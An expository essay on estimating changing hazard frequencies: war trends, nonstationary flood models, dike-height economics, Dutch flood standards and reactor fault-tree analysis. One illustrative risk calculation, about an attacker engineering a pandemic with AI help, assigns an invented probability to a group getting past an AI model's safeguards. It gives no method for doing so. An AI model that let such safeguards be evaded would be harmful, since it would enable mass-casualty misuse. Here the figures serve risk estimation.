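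In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) tracked yearly battle deaths within wars from 1946 to 2008. Deaths sometimes rose or fell tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next, and overall, rises were about as likely as falls. If a small war can grow enormous this way, several decades without an enormous war are weak evidence that the danger has passed.

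Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) nevertheless found a change in the same 95 wars. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, they modelled the full range of war sizes instead of only the largest, and concluded that 1950 is the most likely date for a shift towards smaller wars. The date is uncertain. An earlier analysis by the same team had pointed to 1965, according to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

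Clauset's and Cunen's results conflict less than they seem to. In *Wars and Whales*, Cunen (2018) explains that Clauset tested whether a constant process could have produced the record, while her team's method assumes that exactly one abrupt change occurred and estimates its date. Because that method returns a date even if nothing changed, Cunen recommends also estimating how large the change was. She found a significant drop after 1950 in the size above which a war ranks among the deadliest quarter.

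*Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) looks for changes without fixing their number in advance. The researchers first tested their method on simulated data with heavy tails, then applied it to several kinds of war, including civil wars. In the raw Correlates of War figures, they found two changes, in 1913 and 1946. These dates bracket the world wars, so they fit an exceptionally violent period between two calmer ones at least as well as they fit a new peace. When the researchers divided deaths by world population, possible changes also appeared around 1883 and 1994.

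Dividing war deaths by world population affects the answer more than most of the statistical choices do. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) studied 570 civil and interstate wars and estimated the probability that wars had become less severe after each possible turning point. Averaged over wars of different sizes, this probability never exceeds 0.37 with raw deaths, but with deaths per head of world population it rises above 0.66 for a turning point in 1940 and stays above that level for later ones. Clauset objects that world population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. The adjustment also implies that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Supporters reply that it measures the average person's risk of dying in battle. It is valid for that purpose, but someone who wants to know the chance of another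 war with ten million deaths needs the raw figures.

The strongest evidence for a decline comes from *After the Hemoclysm*, in which Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel used a different list of wars, Project Mars. It covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and does not require the parties to be states. Wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year up to 1950. At that rate, about 82 wars would have been expected to begin in the next 61 years, but 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few wars would be below 0.0001.

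For wars above the median size of 4,178 deaths, the same calculation gives a probability of just over 0.03, but it treats the earlier rate as exactly known. Allowing for chance in the earlier count as well raises the probability to about 0.06, while for wars of all sizes it stays below 0.001. The data provide little evidence about bigger wars. In Spagat and colleagues' own power analysis, their test has less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% drop even at the median size.

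Conventional wars have probably become less frequent since 1950, but nobody can yet tell whether the largest ones have. A planner preparing for another world war should assume a rate close to the long-run rate, and lower it only as far as she trusts explanations for a decline, such as nuclear deterrence.

### Changes in the record

A recorded frequency is the true frequency multiplied by the share of events that somebody records. If that share rises from half to all, the count doubles even though the hazard has not changed. More data and stricter tests cannot fix this, because a statistical test assumes that the share stays constant throughout.

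In the war data, a rule about which states count turns a fall in the frequency of wars into a rise. For the 19th and early 20th centuries, the Correlates of War list of interstate wars includes only those between parties that Britain or France recognised as states. Spagat and colleagues point out that it therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none in China until 1884, long after the Opium Wars. Wars on this list began half as often in the 19th century as after 1950, while in another dataset, Project Mars, they began nearly twice as often.

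Better medicine may have produced an error in the opposite direction. Spagat and colleagues discuss the argument that armies now save many wounded soldiers who would once have died, so some modern wars no longer reach the death toll needed to enter a dataset. They accept the effect but count the saved lives as part of the decline. That is reasonable for someone studying deaths, but less helpful to a planner who wants to know how often governments start wars, because the number of recorded wars could fall even if governments started just as many.

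A planner can guard against changes in reporting by counting only events too large for anyone to overlook, though this leaves a smaller sample and a weaker test. She can also hold the definition and the number of observers fixed, and check whether small events have increased more than large ones. If they have, better reporting is a likely cause. The AI planner will need this check if she counts reported accidents while more and more people are looking for them. Historians are most likely to have missed small wars from long ago, so any such gaps in Project Mars make the fall in the number of wars look smaller than it was.

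### Models that move with time or with a cause

To estimate how large the hazard is now, and not only test whether it has changed, the planner needs a model whose parameters can change over time. The simplest one for counts lets the rate grow exponentially, λ_t = λ_0 × e^(bt), where t is the number of years since the start. If b is zero the rate is constant, and if b is 0.007 it doubles in about a century. She can also make the rate depend on a cause, such as the number of batteries in use in the earlier example.

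Models of flood size work in the same way. A typical model describes the year's highest flow by a location μ, which sets the general level, a scale σ, which sets the spread, and a shape, which controls the tail. The location might follow a straight line, μ_t = α + βt, jump at some date, or level off along an S-shaped logistic curve. A model based on a cause replaces time with a variable such as the paved share of the river basin. Analysts usually keep the shape constant because records are too short to detect a change in it.

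To fit such a model, the analyst treats each year's flood as a draw from that year's distribution and multiplies the probability densities. The product is the likelihood, L, and the best-fitting parameters are those that maximise it. Adding parameters never lowers the maximum L, so analysts compare models using scores that penalise complexity, with lower scores being better. Two common scores are AIC = 2k − 2 ln L and BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and n the number of observations. A third, DIC, is designed for Bayesian models.

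Smith, Skahill and Margo applied these methods to two rivers in Texas in *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis for Urban Watersheds Using Open-Source Bayesian Software* (2026). Brays Bayou, which has a 96-year record, drains a part of Houston that was mostly farmland and natural land before the city spread over it. The O.C. Fisher reservoir, in the dry west of the state, has a 169-year record, but for the first 63 years Smith and colleagues knew only which floods had exceeded the 1936 flood.

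| Flow in cubic metres per second | Brays Bayou, constant | Brays Bayou, with trend | O.C. Fisher, constant | O.C. Fisher, with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year flood | 346 | 511 | 20 | 12 |
| 10-year flood | 744 | 749 | 165 | 85 |
| 100-year flood | 993 | 996 | 947 | 444 |
| 90% interval for the 100-year flood | 912–1,126 | 838–1,172 | 616–1,405 | 232–764 |

At Brays Bayou the trend raises the 2-year flood by 48% and leaves the 100-year flood almost unchanged. The chosen model has a jump in the general level of yearly peaks around 1968 and a gradual fall in their spread on a logarithmic scale. Before the city grew, the yearly peak ranged from about 20 to 300 cubic metres per second, depending on how much water the soil could absorb. Concrete absorbs little in any year, so later peaks ranged from about 200 to 800. The higher level raises floods of every frequency, but the narrower spread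 lowers the rare ones, and the two effects nearly cancel at the 100-year flood. Ignoring the trend would therefore lead a drainage engineer to badly underestimate ordinary floods but would make little difference to the design of a dam.

The evidence for some change there is overwhelming, but the form of the change is less certain. The model with the jump had the best DIC, while a model in which the level rises along a smooth curve had the best AIC and BIC. Smith and colleagues preferred the jump partly because 1968 is close to the start of Houston's fastest growth. Yet they also report that the heaviest building continued into the 2010s, which seems to fit a smooth curve at least as well.

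At O.C. Fisher, floods became smaller, and the 100-year flood fell by 53%. The models gave different predictions for future floods. A wave-shaped trend had the best AIC and DIC, and a straight line had the best BIC. Smith and colleagues rejected the wave because its fitted period of 50 to 60 years matches no known climate cycle in the region. El Niño, for instance, returns every 2 to 7 years. They chose a single downward step, although its DIC was 2.28 points worse, because they could explain a decline. Mesquite and juniper had spread across the basin and drawn water from the soil, while farmers pumped groundwater for irrigation. By the 1960s, these changes had dried up springs that once fed the river.

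Rejecting the wave on physical grounds makes sense, since a planner who believed it would expect large floods to return on schedule. The case for the step over the straight line is weaker, and physical reasoning doesn't settle it. Brush spreads gradually, which favors the line, and the line scores nearly ten points better than the step on AIC, though about five points worse on DIC. But the line would keep falling the further it was extended, while the step stays at today's conditions.

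### Whether stationarity is dead

Hydrologists argue over such choices. In 2008, Milly and colleagues declared stationarity dead, arguing that engineers can no longer take the past as the default guide to the future. In their reply, *Stationarity is undead* (2015), Serinaldi and Kilsby agree that the world changes, but doubt that a more complicated model necessarily gives a better estimate of extreme floods.

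For example, suppose a straight line is fitted to 100 independent yearly values. The standard error of the line's estimate is twice that of a plain average at the end of the record, and 3.6 times that of a plain average 50 years later. The error is larger because the line has one extra parameter to estimate, but the line also removes the bias that comes from ignoring the trend. If the trend really is straight, the line has the smaller expected squared error whenever the true rise over the century exceeds about a third of the standard deviation of a single year's value.

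A rise of exactly that size would be significant in a one-sided 5% test only about a quarter of the time. This favours Milly's side, because a planner who waits for a significant result will often keep the worse model. But the calculation holds only if she knows that the trend is a straight line and will stay one, and Serinaldi and Kilsby deny that she usually knows this. A trend model has to hold for the whole life of the dam or levee. If she chose its form by looking at the data, her interval leaves out the error that this choice can introduce.

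In the Texas study, the trend model for Brays Bayou gives almost the same estimate of the 100-year flood as the constant model, but its interval is about 56% wider. Even this wider interval leaves out uncertainty about whether a jump was the right form for the change.

Wet years on a river also tend to follow wet years. If each year's flow has a correlation of 0.5 with the last, 100 years of data give only as precise an estimate of the average as 33 independent years would. Slater and colleagues warn that a shift lasting 30 years may prove temporary in a longer record, and that a trend can depend on the start and end dates the analyst chooses. Serinaldi and Kilsby re-examined three rivers, including the Red River at Fargo, which has long dry and wet periods.

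Serinaldi and Kilsby recommend a trend model only when a well-defined mechanism is behind the change. Otherwise they would keep the constant model and widen its uncertainty to allow for persistence. This seems right for most single rivers, and Slater and colleagues largely agree. But the constant model also assumes that the frequency will stay the same, which is probably false when a city is paving over the river basin.

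### The cost of each error

A planner can act on a trend that does not exist (a type I error) or miss one that does (a type II error). Rosner, Vogel and Kirshen, in *A risk-based approach to flood management decisions in a nonstationary world* (2014), object that flood managers traditionally test for the first error and pay little or no attention to the second. According to *How should flood risk assessments be done in a changing climate?* (2014), a summary of the paper, their method still starts by assuming there is no trend, but it also estimates the damage that could result if managers overlooked a real one.

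Suppose a flood that has come once every ten years on average does $20 million of damage each time, and a $60 million wall would prevent it for 25 years. If the rate is unchanged, the wall prevents $50 million of damage on average, so building it loses $10 million. If the rate has doubled, the wall prevents $100 million of damage on average, so building it saves $40 million. If p is the probability that the rate has doubled, building is the better choice when 40p is greater than 10(1 − p), or when p is above 20%.

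Suppose the planner began with a 15% probability that the rate had doubled, and four floods have come in 20 years instead of the expected two. The chance of four or more floods at the old rate is 14%, so a test at the 5% significance level would not detect an increase. But four floods are 2.2 times as likely if the rate has doubled. That raises her probability of a doubling from 15% to about 28%, so she should build the wall. If she had relied on the test, she would have waited for a sixth flood, and over 20 years the test would miss a real doubling almost four times in five.

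Planners can use what they know about causes to set the starting probability. A planner in a fast-growing city has good reason to start well above 15%, and may not need any flood data to justify the wall. A planner who knows of no mechanism for a change should start lower, and four floods might not be enough to persuade her.

The consequences of a mistake can also make the planner more cautious about accepting a trend. Smith and colleagues suggest that the decline at O.C. Fisher could let the reservoir's managers store drinking water in some of the space now kept empty for floods. This would give a dry region more water if the decline is real, but if it isn't, the managers will have given up flood storage while facing a 100-year flood more than twice as large as the one they planned for. They should therefore require stronger evidence of a trend than a drainage engineer in Houston needs before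 ordering bigger pipes.

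## Acting when the frequency is known and the trend can be modelled

A planner who accepts that a hazard is growing still has to decide how much protection to build. Engineers usually express that choice as a return period, for example by specifying a wall high enough for the 100-year flood. If the yearly chance of flooding is changing, more than one wall height can meet that specification.

### The 100-year flood under a trend

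Suppose a flood has a 1% chance of happening this year, and this chance grows by 2% a year, to 1.02% next year. At this year's odds, it is a 100-year flood. In the fiftieth year its chance will be 2.6%, which makes it a 38-year flood. The average wait for the flood, starting today, is 47 years.

The average wait comes from a formula that Calvani and Perona (2026), in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, take from earlier work. If p_j is the chance of the flood in the year that starts j years from now, the expected waiting time in years is

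T = 1 + (1 − p_0) + (1 − p_0)(1 − p_1) + (1 − p_0)(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) + …

Each term is the chance that the town has stayed dry up to that point. With a constant chance p, the sum is 1/p, the ordinary return period. Because the sum can have thousands of terms, Calvani and Perona suggest using 1/p for the current year when the return period changes slowly. They report an error of about 5% for the best parameters they tested. In the example, the return period changes too fast for this shortcut. It shrinks by about two years each year, and the shortcut would give 100 years instead of 47.

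The other replacement is the chance of at least one failure during the design life, the n years for which the defence has to last:

R = 1 − (1 − p_0)(1 − p_1) … (1 − p_(n−1))

| Yearly chance, starting at 1% | Average wait | Chance of at least one flood in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 years | 39% |
| Grows by 2% a year | 47 years | 57% |
| Shrinks by 2% a year | Infinite | 27% |

In the last row, the chance of a flood keeps shrinking, so there is a 61% probability that the flood never comes, which makes the average wait infinite. The failure chance avoids this problem and covers only the years in which the wall will stand. The planner can also use it to decide how high to build. To hold the 50-year risk at 39% despite the growing chance of a flood, she needs a wall that this year's floods have a 0.59% chance of topping, so she should build for what is now the 170-year flood.

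### The best height for a dike

Neither measure determines how much risk is acceptable. The standard economic answer dates from the North Sea flood of 1 February 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands and did 1.5 to 2 billion guilders of damage. Dutch engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, looked for the dike height that minimises the cost of building plus the expected cost of future floods.

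He could do this because the tide records at Hook of Holland follow a simple pattern. The chance that the sea exceeds a given level in a year falls exponentially as the level rises. If the present yearly chance of a flood is p, raising the dike by h metres cuts it to p × e^(−ah), where a measures how fast the chance falls with height. The other quantities in a simple version of his problem are

- V, the loss if the dike fails
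- I, the cost of each extra metre of height
- r, the discount rate, at which the planner marks down future costs for each year of delay
- g, the rate at which the hazard (here, the expected yearly loss) grows

The expected loss in year t is p × V × e^(−ah) × e^(gt), and discounting multiplies it by e^(−rt). Adding up all future years gives a present value of pVe^(−ah)/(r − g), so the total cost is

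I × h + pVe^(−ah)/(r − g)

An extra metre costs I and saves expected losses at a rate of apVe^(−ah)/(r − g). The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

h = (1/a) × ln(apV / (I(r − g)))

If a is 2.3 per metre, each metre of height cuts the chance of a flood about tenfold. With p at 1%, V at €10 billion, I at €40 million per metre and r at 4%, the best height is 2.16 m without a trend. If g is 2%, the best height is 2.46 m, and the extra 30 cm costs €12 million.

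The trend makes so little difference because g is inside a logarithm. Going from no growth to 2% halves r − g, which adds 30 cm, the same as doubling the loss V. Misjudging the trend adds little cost for the same reason. If the planner builds 2.16 m and the hazard grows, her total cost is about €5 million above the minimum of €116 million. If she builds 2.46 m and the hazard stays constant, it is about €3 million above the minimum of €104 million. Doing nothing would leave her with expected losses of at least €2,500 million.

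If she thinks the two growth rates are equally likely, her best height is 2.34 m, and learning the true rate before she builds would save her only about €1 million on average. She should not pay more than that for a study of the trend, or delay the work to argue about it.

This reassurance no longer holds as g approaches the discount rate, r. The best height is 3.76 m when g is 3.9%, 4.77 m when it is 3.99%, and infinite when it is 4%. At 4%, losses grow as fast as discounting shrinks them, so every future year adds as much to the sum as the first, and the sum has no limit. The formula fails because it assumes that the yearly chance can grow forever, although no probability can exceed 1, and that the planner must do all her building today.

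This simple version fails with Van Dantzig's own figures. In his most cautious case, expected losses grew by 4.6% a year, faster than the discount rate of 4%. Rising wealth contributed 2 points of this growth, and the sinking of the dikes relative to the sea contributed the other 2.6. He therefore assumed that the Dutch would restore the height lost to sinking every 75 years, which left only the growth of wealth in his formula. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, points out that the Dutch economy then grew by about 3.8% a year. With that figure, just below the discount rate, even Van Dantzig's formula gives an absurdly high dike.

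### Building in stages

Eijgenraam's remedy is to raise the dike in stages. The planner lets the expected yearly loss rise to an upper limit, raises the dike enough to bring the loss down to a lower limit, and repeats this whenever the loss reaches the upper limit again. The best height for each stage stays finite even if g exceeds r, because each stage only has to last until the next. With Van Dantzig's cautious figures, the first heightening is 2.36 m, and later ones add 1.29 m every 73 years. High fixed costs, such as setting up the work, favour larger and less frequent stages. *Optimal strategies for flood prevention*, by Eijgenraam, Brekelmans and colleagues, derives a periodic plan of this kind as the true optimum for their improved version of Van Dantzig's model.

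Staging adds the question of when to build. Eijgenraam's rule is to start when the expected loss prevented in the first year equals a year's interest on the construction cost. A project can have large net benefits and still fail this test. Suppose a €100 million wall would prevent €3 million of expected loss in its first year, and this benefit grows by 3% a year. At a 4% discount rate, the benefits are worth €300 million today. But delaying by a year saves €4 million in interest and gives up €3 million of protection, so the planner does better to wait about ten years, until the annual benefit reaches €4 million. Building now would still produce a net gain of €200 million, which is less than €5 million below the gain from waiting.

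Waiting can be worth much more if the planner will learn something in the meantime. Suppose the €100 million wall will prevent either €8 million or €1 million of expected loss a year, with equal probability, and she will find out which in ten years. Building now has an average net value of €12.5 million. Waiting, and building only if the figure is €8 million, has an average net value of about €34 million, even after allowing for ten years without protection. Waiting is worth more because she avoids spending €100 million on a wall that prevents only €1 million of expected loss a year.

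This advantage disappears if the answer takes longer than about 35 years. A planner may need 90 years of records to detect a doubling in the frequency of a once-a-decade flood. For rare events, waiting therefore usually makes sense only if she expects to learn from something other than the events themselves, such as sea-level measurements.

### The Dutch standards

Until 2017, Dutch law set a separate standard for each dike ring, an area enclosed by a connected line of dikes, dunes and high ground. According to Kind's *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, these standards ranged from 1/1,250 a year along the upper Rhine and Meuse to 1/10,000 in the most densely populated west. Only the standard for Central Holland came from a full comparison of costs and benefits. The first Delta Committee, which advised the government after 1953, set the other coastal standards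 by comparing possible damage there with damage in Central Holland, without counting the cost of the dikes.

In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making all the standards at least ten times stricter, because population and wealth had grown so much. It had not compared costs and benefits either. The government asked researchers to do so, and they built a model on Eijgenraam's staged plan and ran it for the larger dike rings. *A mixed integer non-linear optimization approach to optimize dike heights* (Brekelmans, Roos and colleagues, 2014) describes how the model allows for differences between sections of the same ring. In the results for twelve rings, five needed work at once, while another could wait 140 years. The researchers used a discount rate of 2.47% and economic growth of 1.9%. The gap between these rates is so small that, with *a* equal to 2.3 per metre, a water level rising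 by a quarter of a centimetre a year would make the one-off formula fail, so in practice they needed the staged approach.

Under a staged plan, the ideal flood probability drops after each heightening and then slowly rises until the next. The legal standard has to be a single number, so Kind used a "middle probability" between the lowest level, just after building, and the highest tolerable level, just before it. A dike that passes the middle value has about 20 years left before it reaches the upper limit, which is roughly how long the Dutch take to complete a large flood project. The standard therefore works as a signal to start planning, and Kind warns that policymakers must accept that dikes will fail to meet it for some years. The 20-year margin matters because the model leaves out construction time.

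The results depend mainly on how much damage a flood would do compared with the cost of cutting its probability tenfold:

| Dike ring area | Flood damage in 2050 | Cost of a tenfold cut | Damage divided by cost | Best standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Central Holland, near Rotterdam | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 216 | 1/13,700 |
| Betuwe and neighbouring areas | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 83 | 1/2,700 |
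| Zutphen | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 189 | 1/8,700 |

A flood at Zutphen would do less than a tenth as much damage as one in the area near Rotterdam, but Zutphen should have a fairly similar protection standard because its dikes are cheap to raise. The Betuwe has long dikes, so protection there is expensive. Across all the areas, Kind found that the best return period is about 38 times the ratio of damage to cost. The simple formula gives a similar rule, with a multiplier of 42 at Kind's 5.5% discount rate and without a trend.

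*Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues, 2014) found that a tenfold increase in standards everywhere was unnecessary. It recommended stricter standards in only three regions: parts of the Rhine and Meuse, the south of Flevoland with the fast-growing city of Almere, and some areas near Rotterdam. It estimated that the committee's proposal would cost €11.5 billion and that its own would save about €7.8 billion. The government accepted the results as a basis for legislation in 2012, and the committee's chairman agreed with them later that year. The new standards took effect on 1 January 2017, according to the Delta Programme, the national flood-protection plan. They limit the yearly chance of failure for each stretch of dike, whereas the old law set one standard for a whole ring. They also reflect limits on the risk of death,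 which can require more protection than the economic calculation does.

The individual numbers are much less certain than the overall pattern. When Kind varied the inputs at random, the 80% interval for a typical standard ran from 1/1,000 to 1/5,000. Where each extra metre of dike height cuts the chance of flooding tenfold, this range amounts to about 70 cm. But the ranking of the areas, which was enough to reject a uniform increase, hardly changed.

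A much simpler method gives nearly the same answers. *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* (den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok, 2025) added trends and repeated heightening to Van Dantzig's formula and applied it to 73 stretches of dike. The resulting return periods differed from Kind's by about 5% on average, or by about 10% with a discount rate of 3%. This is good evidence that a planner can do without the heavy computing. It is weaker evidence that the standards are right, since both methods consider only water coming over the top of the dike.

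### Safety margins

Van Dantzig had only rough estimates for most of his inputs, which he called "doubtful constants". To be safe, he gave every constant the worst value he considered realistic. This led to a dike height of 6.73 m at Hook of Holland. He thought this rather pessimistic and judged that about 6 m would be enough. The government chose a design level of 5 m.

Half a century later, Eijgenraam compared these forecasts with what had happened. The economy had grown almost twice as fast as Van Dantzig assumed in his cautious case, but the relative sea level had risen only about a fifth as fast. The two errors nearly cancelled, so expected losses had grown by 4.4% a year instead of 4.6%. With the actual growth rates, Eijgenraam's method gives a height of 6.58 m. The "pessimistic" answer was close to this, while the answer that had looked reasonable was about half a metre too low.

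One case in which two errors happened to cancel can't show that worst-case planning is generally right. But a margin is good value here because its cost rises in proportion to height while the danger falls exponentially. In the earlier example, an extra half metre costs €20 million and cuts the remaining risk by about two-thirds. Planners have less reason to add a large margin if the cost of protection rises steeply, or if the risk falls only in proportion to spending.

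A margin also covers only the kind of failure it was meant for. The first Delta Committee accepted 5 m partly because it guessed that real floods would be 12.5 times rarer than water levels above the design level. But Kind reports that floods are two to five times more likely than the old standards imply. One important reason is piping, in which water seeps under a dike and washes out the soil that supports it. Extra height does little to prevent this. Eijgenraam gives the example of New Orleans, where flood defences collapsed under water pressure long before the water reached the top.

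### Trends that do not last

The shape of a trend may make little difference over the period of the data but a large difference later. Suppose a yearly chance of 1% rises either by 0.02 percentage points a year or by 2% of its current value each year. The two trends are almost the same at first, and after 50 years they reach 2% and 2.7%. After 200 years they reach 5% and 52%. If the chance instead falls by 0.02 percentage points a year, it reaches zero after 50 years, and the model then predicts negative probabilities.

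A planner who builds only once depends heavily on those distant years. With r at 4%, the share of discounted losses in the dike formula that comes after year 50 rises from 14% with no trend to 37% with g at 2%. Building in stages protects her from much of this error, because she relies on the trend only until the next heightening, when she can fit a new one.

The trend may also change because the cause of the floods changes. Vorogushyn, a flood scientist, warns in the European Geosciences Union's *Doing flood frequency hydrology in a non-stationary climate* that a warmer climate can alter which type of flood dominates a river. A record made up mainly of snowmelt floods, for example, would be a poor basis for predicting floods caused by heavy rain. He and his colleagues therefore use air pressure patterns and temperatures from climate models to generate thousands of years of artificial daily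 weather. They run that weather through a model of the river basin and calculate the new frequencies from the simulated floods. Vorogushyn says that the method still needs thorough testing.

A simpler approach is to relate past floods to a climate variable instead of to time. *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* tried both. Of its 153 river gauges with a trend or change point, 137 met the requirements for an adjustment based on time, and 98 met those for one based on yearly rain, snow or temperature. Where both methods worked, they gave similar estimates of the 1% flood. But those estimates were for conditions in 2020, so the agreement does not show that either method would predict the floods of 2070.

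### Re-estimating and repricing

Regularly re-estimating a risk catches a bad forecast before it does much harm. Dutch water authorities must check their main flood defences against the standards every twelve years, according to *Assessing safety*, a page by HHNK, the authority for the area north of Amsterdam. The first round under the new standards ended in 2022, and the Delta Programme found that 1,500 km of dikes needed strengthening by 2050. In *Minister of I&W must look beyond 2050* (2023), the Netherlands Court of Audit put the cost at more than €13 billion and criticised the government for favouring dikes over measures behind them, such as overflow areas. In September 2026 the official in charge of the programme said the country must double its yearly spending on water, according to IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns*.

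These checks compare the dikes with the standards, but the standards also go out of date. As wealth grows, the optimal flood probability falls, while the legal standard stays the same until parliament changes it. Den Heijer and colleagues designed their simple formula partly so that engineers could update a standard when they plan a new dike. New knowledge can matter as much as gradual growth. The dikes held during high water on the Rhine in 1993 and 1995, but experts then revised their estimates of the flood probability there, which led to a €2.2 billion programme of river works.

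An insurer can correct its mistakes faster because a typical policy lasts only a year. It needs to estimate only the next year's rate, and it can raise the premium when that rate goes up. Its main problem is that premiums based on past losses lag behind the trend. If losses grow by 2% a year, a premium equal to the average loss of the past 20 years will be about 18% too low. A five-year average will be only 6% too low, but it uses less data. An insurer with 100 independent claims a year can still use the shorter period, because chance will typically change a five-year total of 500 claims by only 4% or 5%.

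This works only if the claims are independent. Suppose 10,000 insured houses stand behind one dike that has a 1% chance of failing each year. The expected number of claims is still 100 a year, but in almost every year there are none, and about once a century there are 10,000. A five-year record has a 95% chance of containing no claims. An insurer that relied on such a record would cut its premiums towards zero while the danger was growing.

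Insurers can account for losses that happen together by simulating floods, each with all the losses it would cause. Kolen and Nicolai (2025), in *BREACH-METHOD*, propose a way to generate such floods for the Netherlands. They criticise the official Dutch method for treating sections of dike as independent. If ten sections each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a year and would each cause €1 billion of damage, the expected loss would be €10 million a year whether or not the failures were linked. If the failures were independent, there would be about a 1% chance of losing €1 billion in a year, and a much larger loss would be very unlikely. If all ten sections always failed together, there would be a 0.1% chance of losing €10 billion, which could bankrupt an insurer that had prepared for the smaller loss.

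Governments face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Van Dantzig pointed out that after a large enough flood, the country would lack the resources to house people and reclaim the land, and losses would jump out of proportion to the flooded area. He could not say how large a flood would cause this, so he left the effect out of his formula and suggested that the authorities choose a multiplier for V to cover such effects and the loss of life.

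Kind added a premium for people's aversion to large losses, but its size depends on how much the government compensates households after a flood. The premium is 8% of the material damage if the government covers 75% of their losses, and 41% if it covers 50%. Kind used the 8% premium, although Dutch law does not oblige the government to pay any fixed share.

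## Estimating a hazard without a record from its causes

Van Dantzig could calculate a dike height because he had tide records. When an event has never happened, a planner can split it into steps and estimate each one, since some of the steps have usually happened before or can be tested. Nuclear engineers turned to this method because they had few alternatives. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission used a poll of experts to estimate the chance of a major accident at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Commission admitted that nobody knew the real figure. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT replaced the poll with a calculation.

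### Trees and networks

Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees, both described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe that drains a reactor's cooling water, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works back to its causes. Causes that must occur together meet at an AND gate, where the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Causes that are each enough on their own meet at an OR gate. If two such causes, A and B, are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

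Suppose emergency cooling fails only if two pumps both fail, and each pump has an independent 1% chance of failing. The AND gate multiplies these chances to give 0.01%. If both pumps also depend on one power supply that has a 0.1% chance of failing, the OR gate raises the total to about 0.11%. The second pump then cuts the chance of failure by a factor of about 10 instead of 100.

The AI planner can estimate the risk of her catastrophe in the same way. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that some group tries to start a pandemic by engineering a disease with AI's help. The group has a 20% chance of getting past the AI model's safeguards. If it does, it has a 5% chance of producing a working pathogen, and the resulting outbreak has a 10% chance of escaping control. Multiplying these invented figures gives an annual risk of 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

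That product is right only if the steps are independent, and they probably aren't, because a skilled group will do better at all of them. Suppose one group in ten is skilled:

| Step | All groups, on average | Skilled groups | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets past the safeguards | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Produces a working pathogen | 5% | 32% | 2% |
| Outbreak escapes control | 10% | 55% | 5% |
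| Product of the three | 0.1% | 11.4% | 0.015% |

The averages are the same as before, but the chance that an attempt succeeds is now 1.16% (a tenth of 11.4% plus nine-tenths of 0.015%). The yearly risk is 0.12%, nearly twelve times the first answer. The planner could have avoided this mistake by asking how likely a group was to complete each step if it had completed the earlier ones. The answers would then have been 20%, 12% and 49%, because most groups that reach the last step are skilled.

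A Bayesian network is a diagram of such dependencies. Each variable is a node with a probability for each of its possible states, and an arrow links it to any node whose probabilities depend on it. In the example, skill would be a node with arrows to the three steps. The planner can also reason backwards through the network. If she learns that a group has got past the safeguards, the chance that it is skilled rises from 10% to about a third, and her estimates for the remaining steps rise too. The drawback is that a network can need many inputs. A node that depends on ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination.

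A network can't correct for a pathway that the planner left out. Errors in the individual probabilities can make the total too high or too low, but omitting a pathway always makes it too low. Suppose she considered only deliberate attacks, but there is also a one in 2,000 chance each year that researchers using the same AI tools start a pandemic by accident. That is five times her first estimate for attacks, and including it brings the total to about 0.17%.

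### Reactors

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a paper for NASA by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, compares this prediction with the accident record. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents with core melting: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the prediction. For the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included two of the accidents, the paper gives a rate ten times the prediction.

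Three accidents are not many to judge by. At the predicted rate, we would expect 0.75 accidents, and three or more would happen about 4% of the time. A 95% interval for the ratio of the true rate to the predicted rate runs from just under 1 to about 12. The factor of ten is probably too high, because the period used to calculate it was chosen after the two accidents were known. The prediction was also for American reactors, and only Three Mile Island was in the United States.

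The causes of the accidents are more informative than their number. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the main problem at Three Mile Island was that control-room instruments did not let the operators diagnose what was happening, a problem the study had left out of its estimate of how often emergency cooling would fail. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not yet cover. Only Fukushima was a type of accident that analysts had included, and one such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction. The method may have worked well for the types of accident it included, though a single accident is weak evidence.

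The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly concludes in its history of the study that fault trees were good at exposing unexpected weaknesses, but that the probabilities calculated from them were realistic only if engineers had enough data and could think of the important accident sequences. In a later reassessment, the NRC listed problems that analysts had recognised less well in 1975, including leaking pump seals, dependencies between systems, and single causes that disable several components at once. It also found new ways for operators to recover from a developing accident, so not every finding raised the estimated risk.

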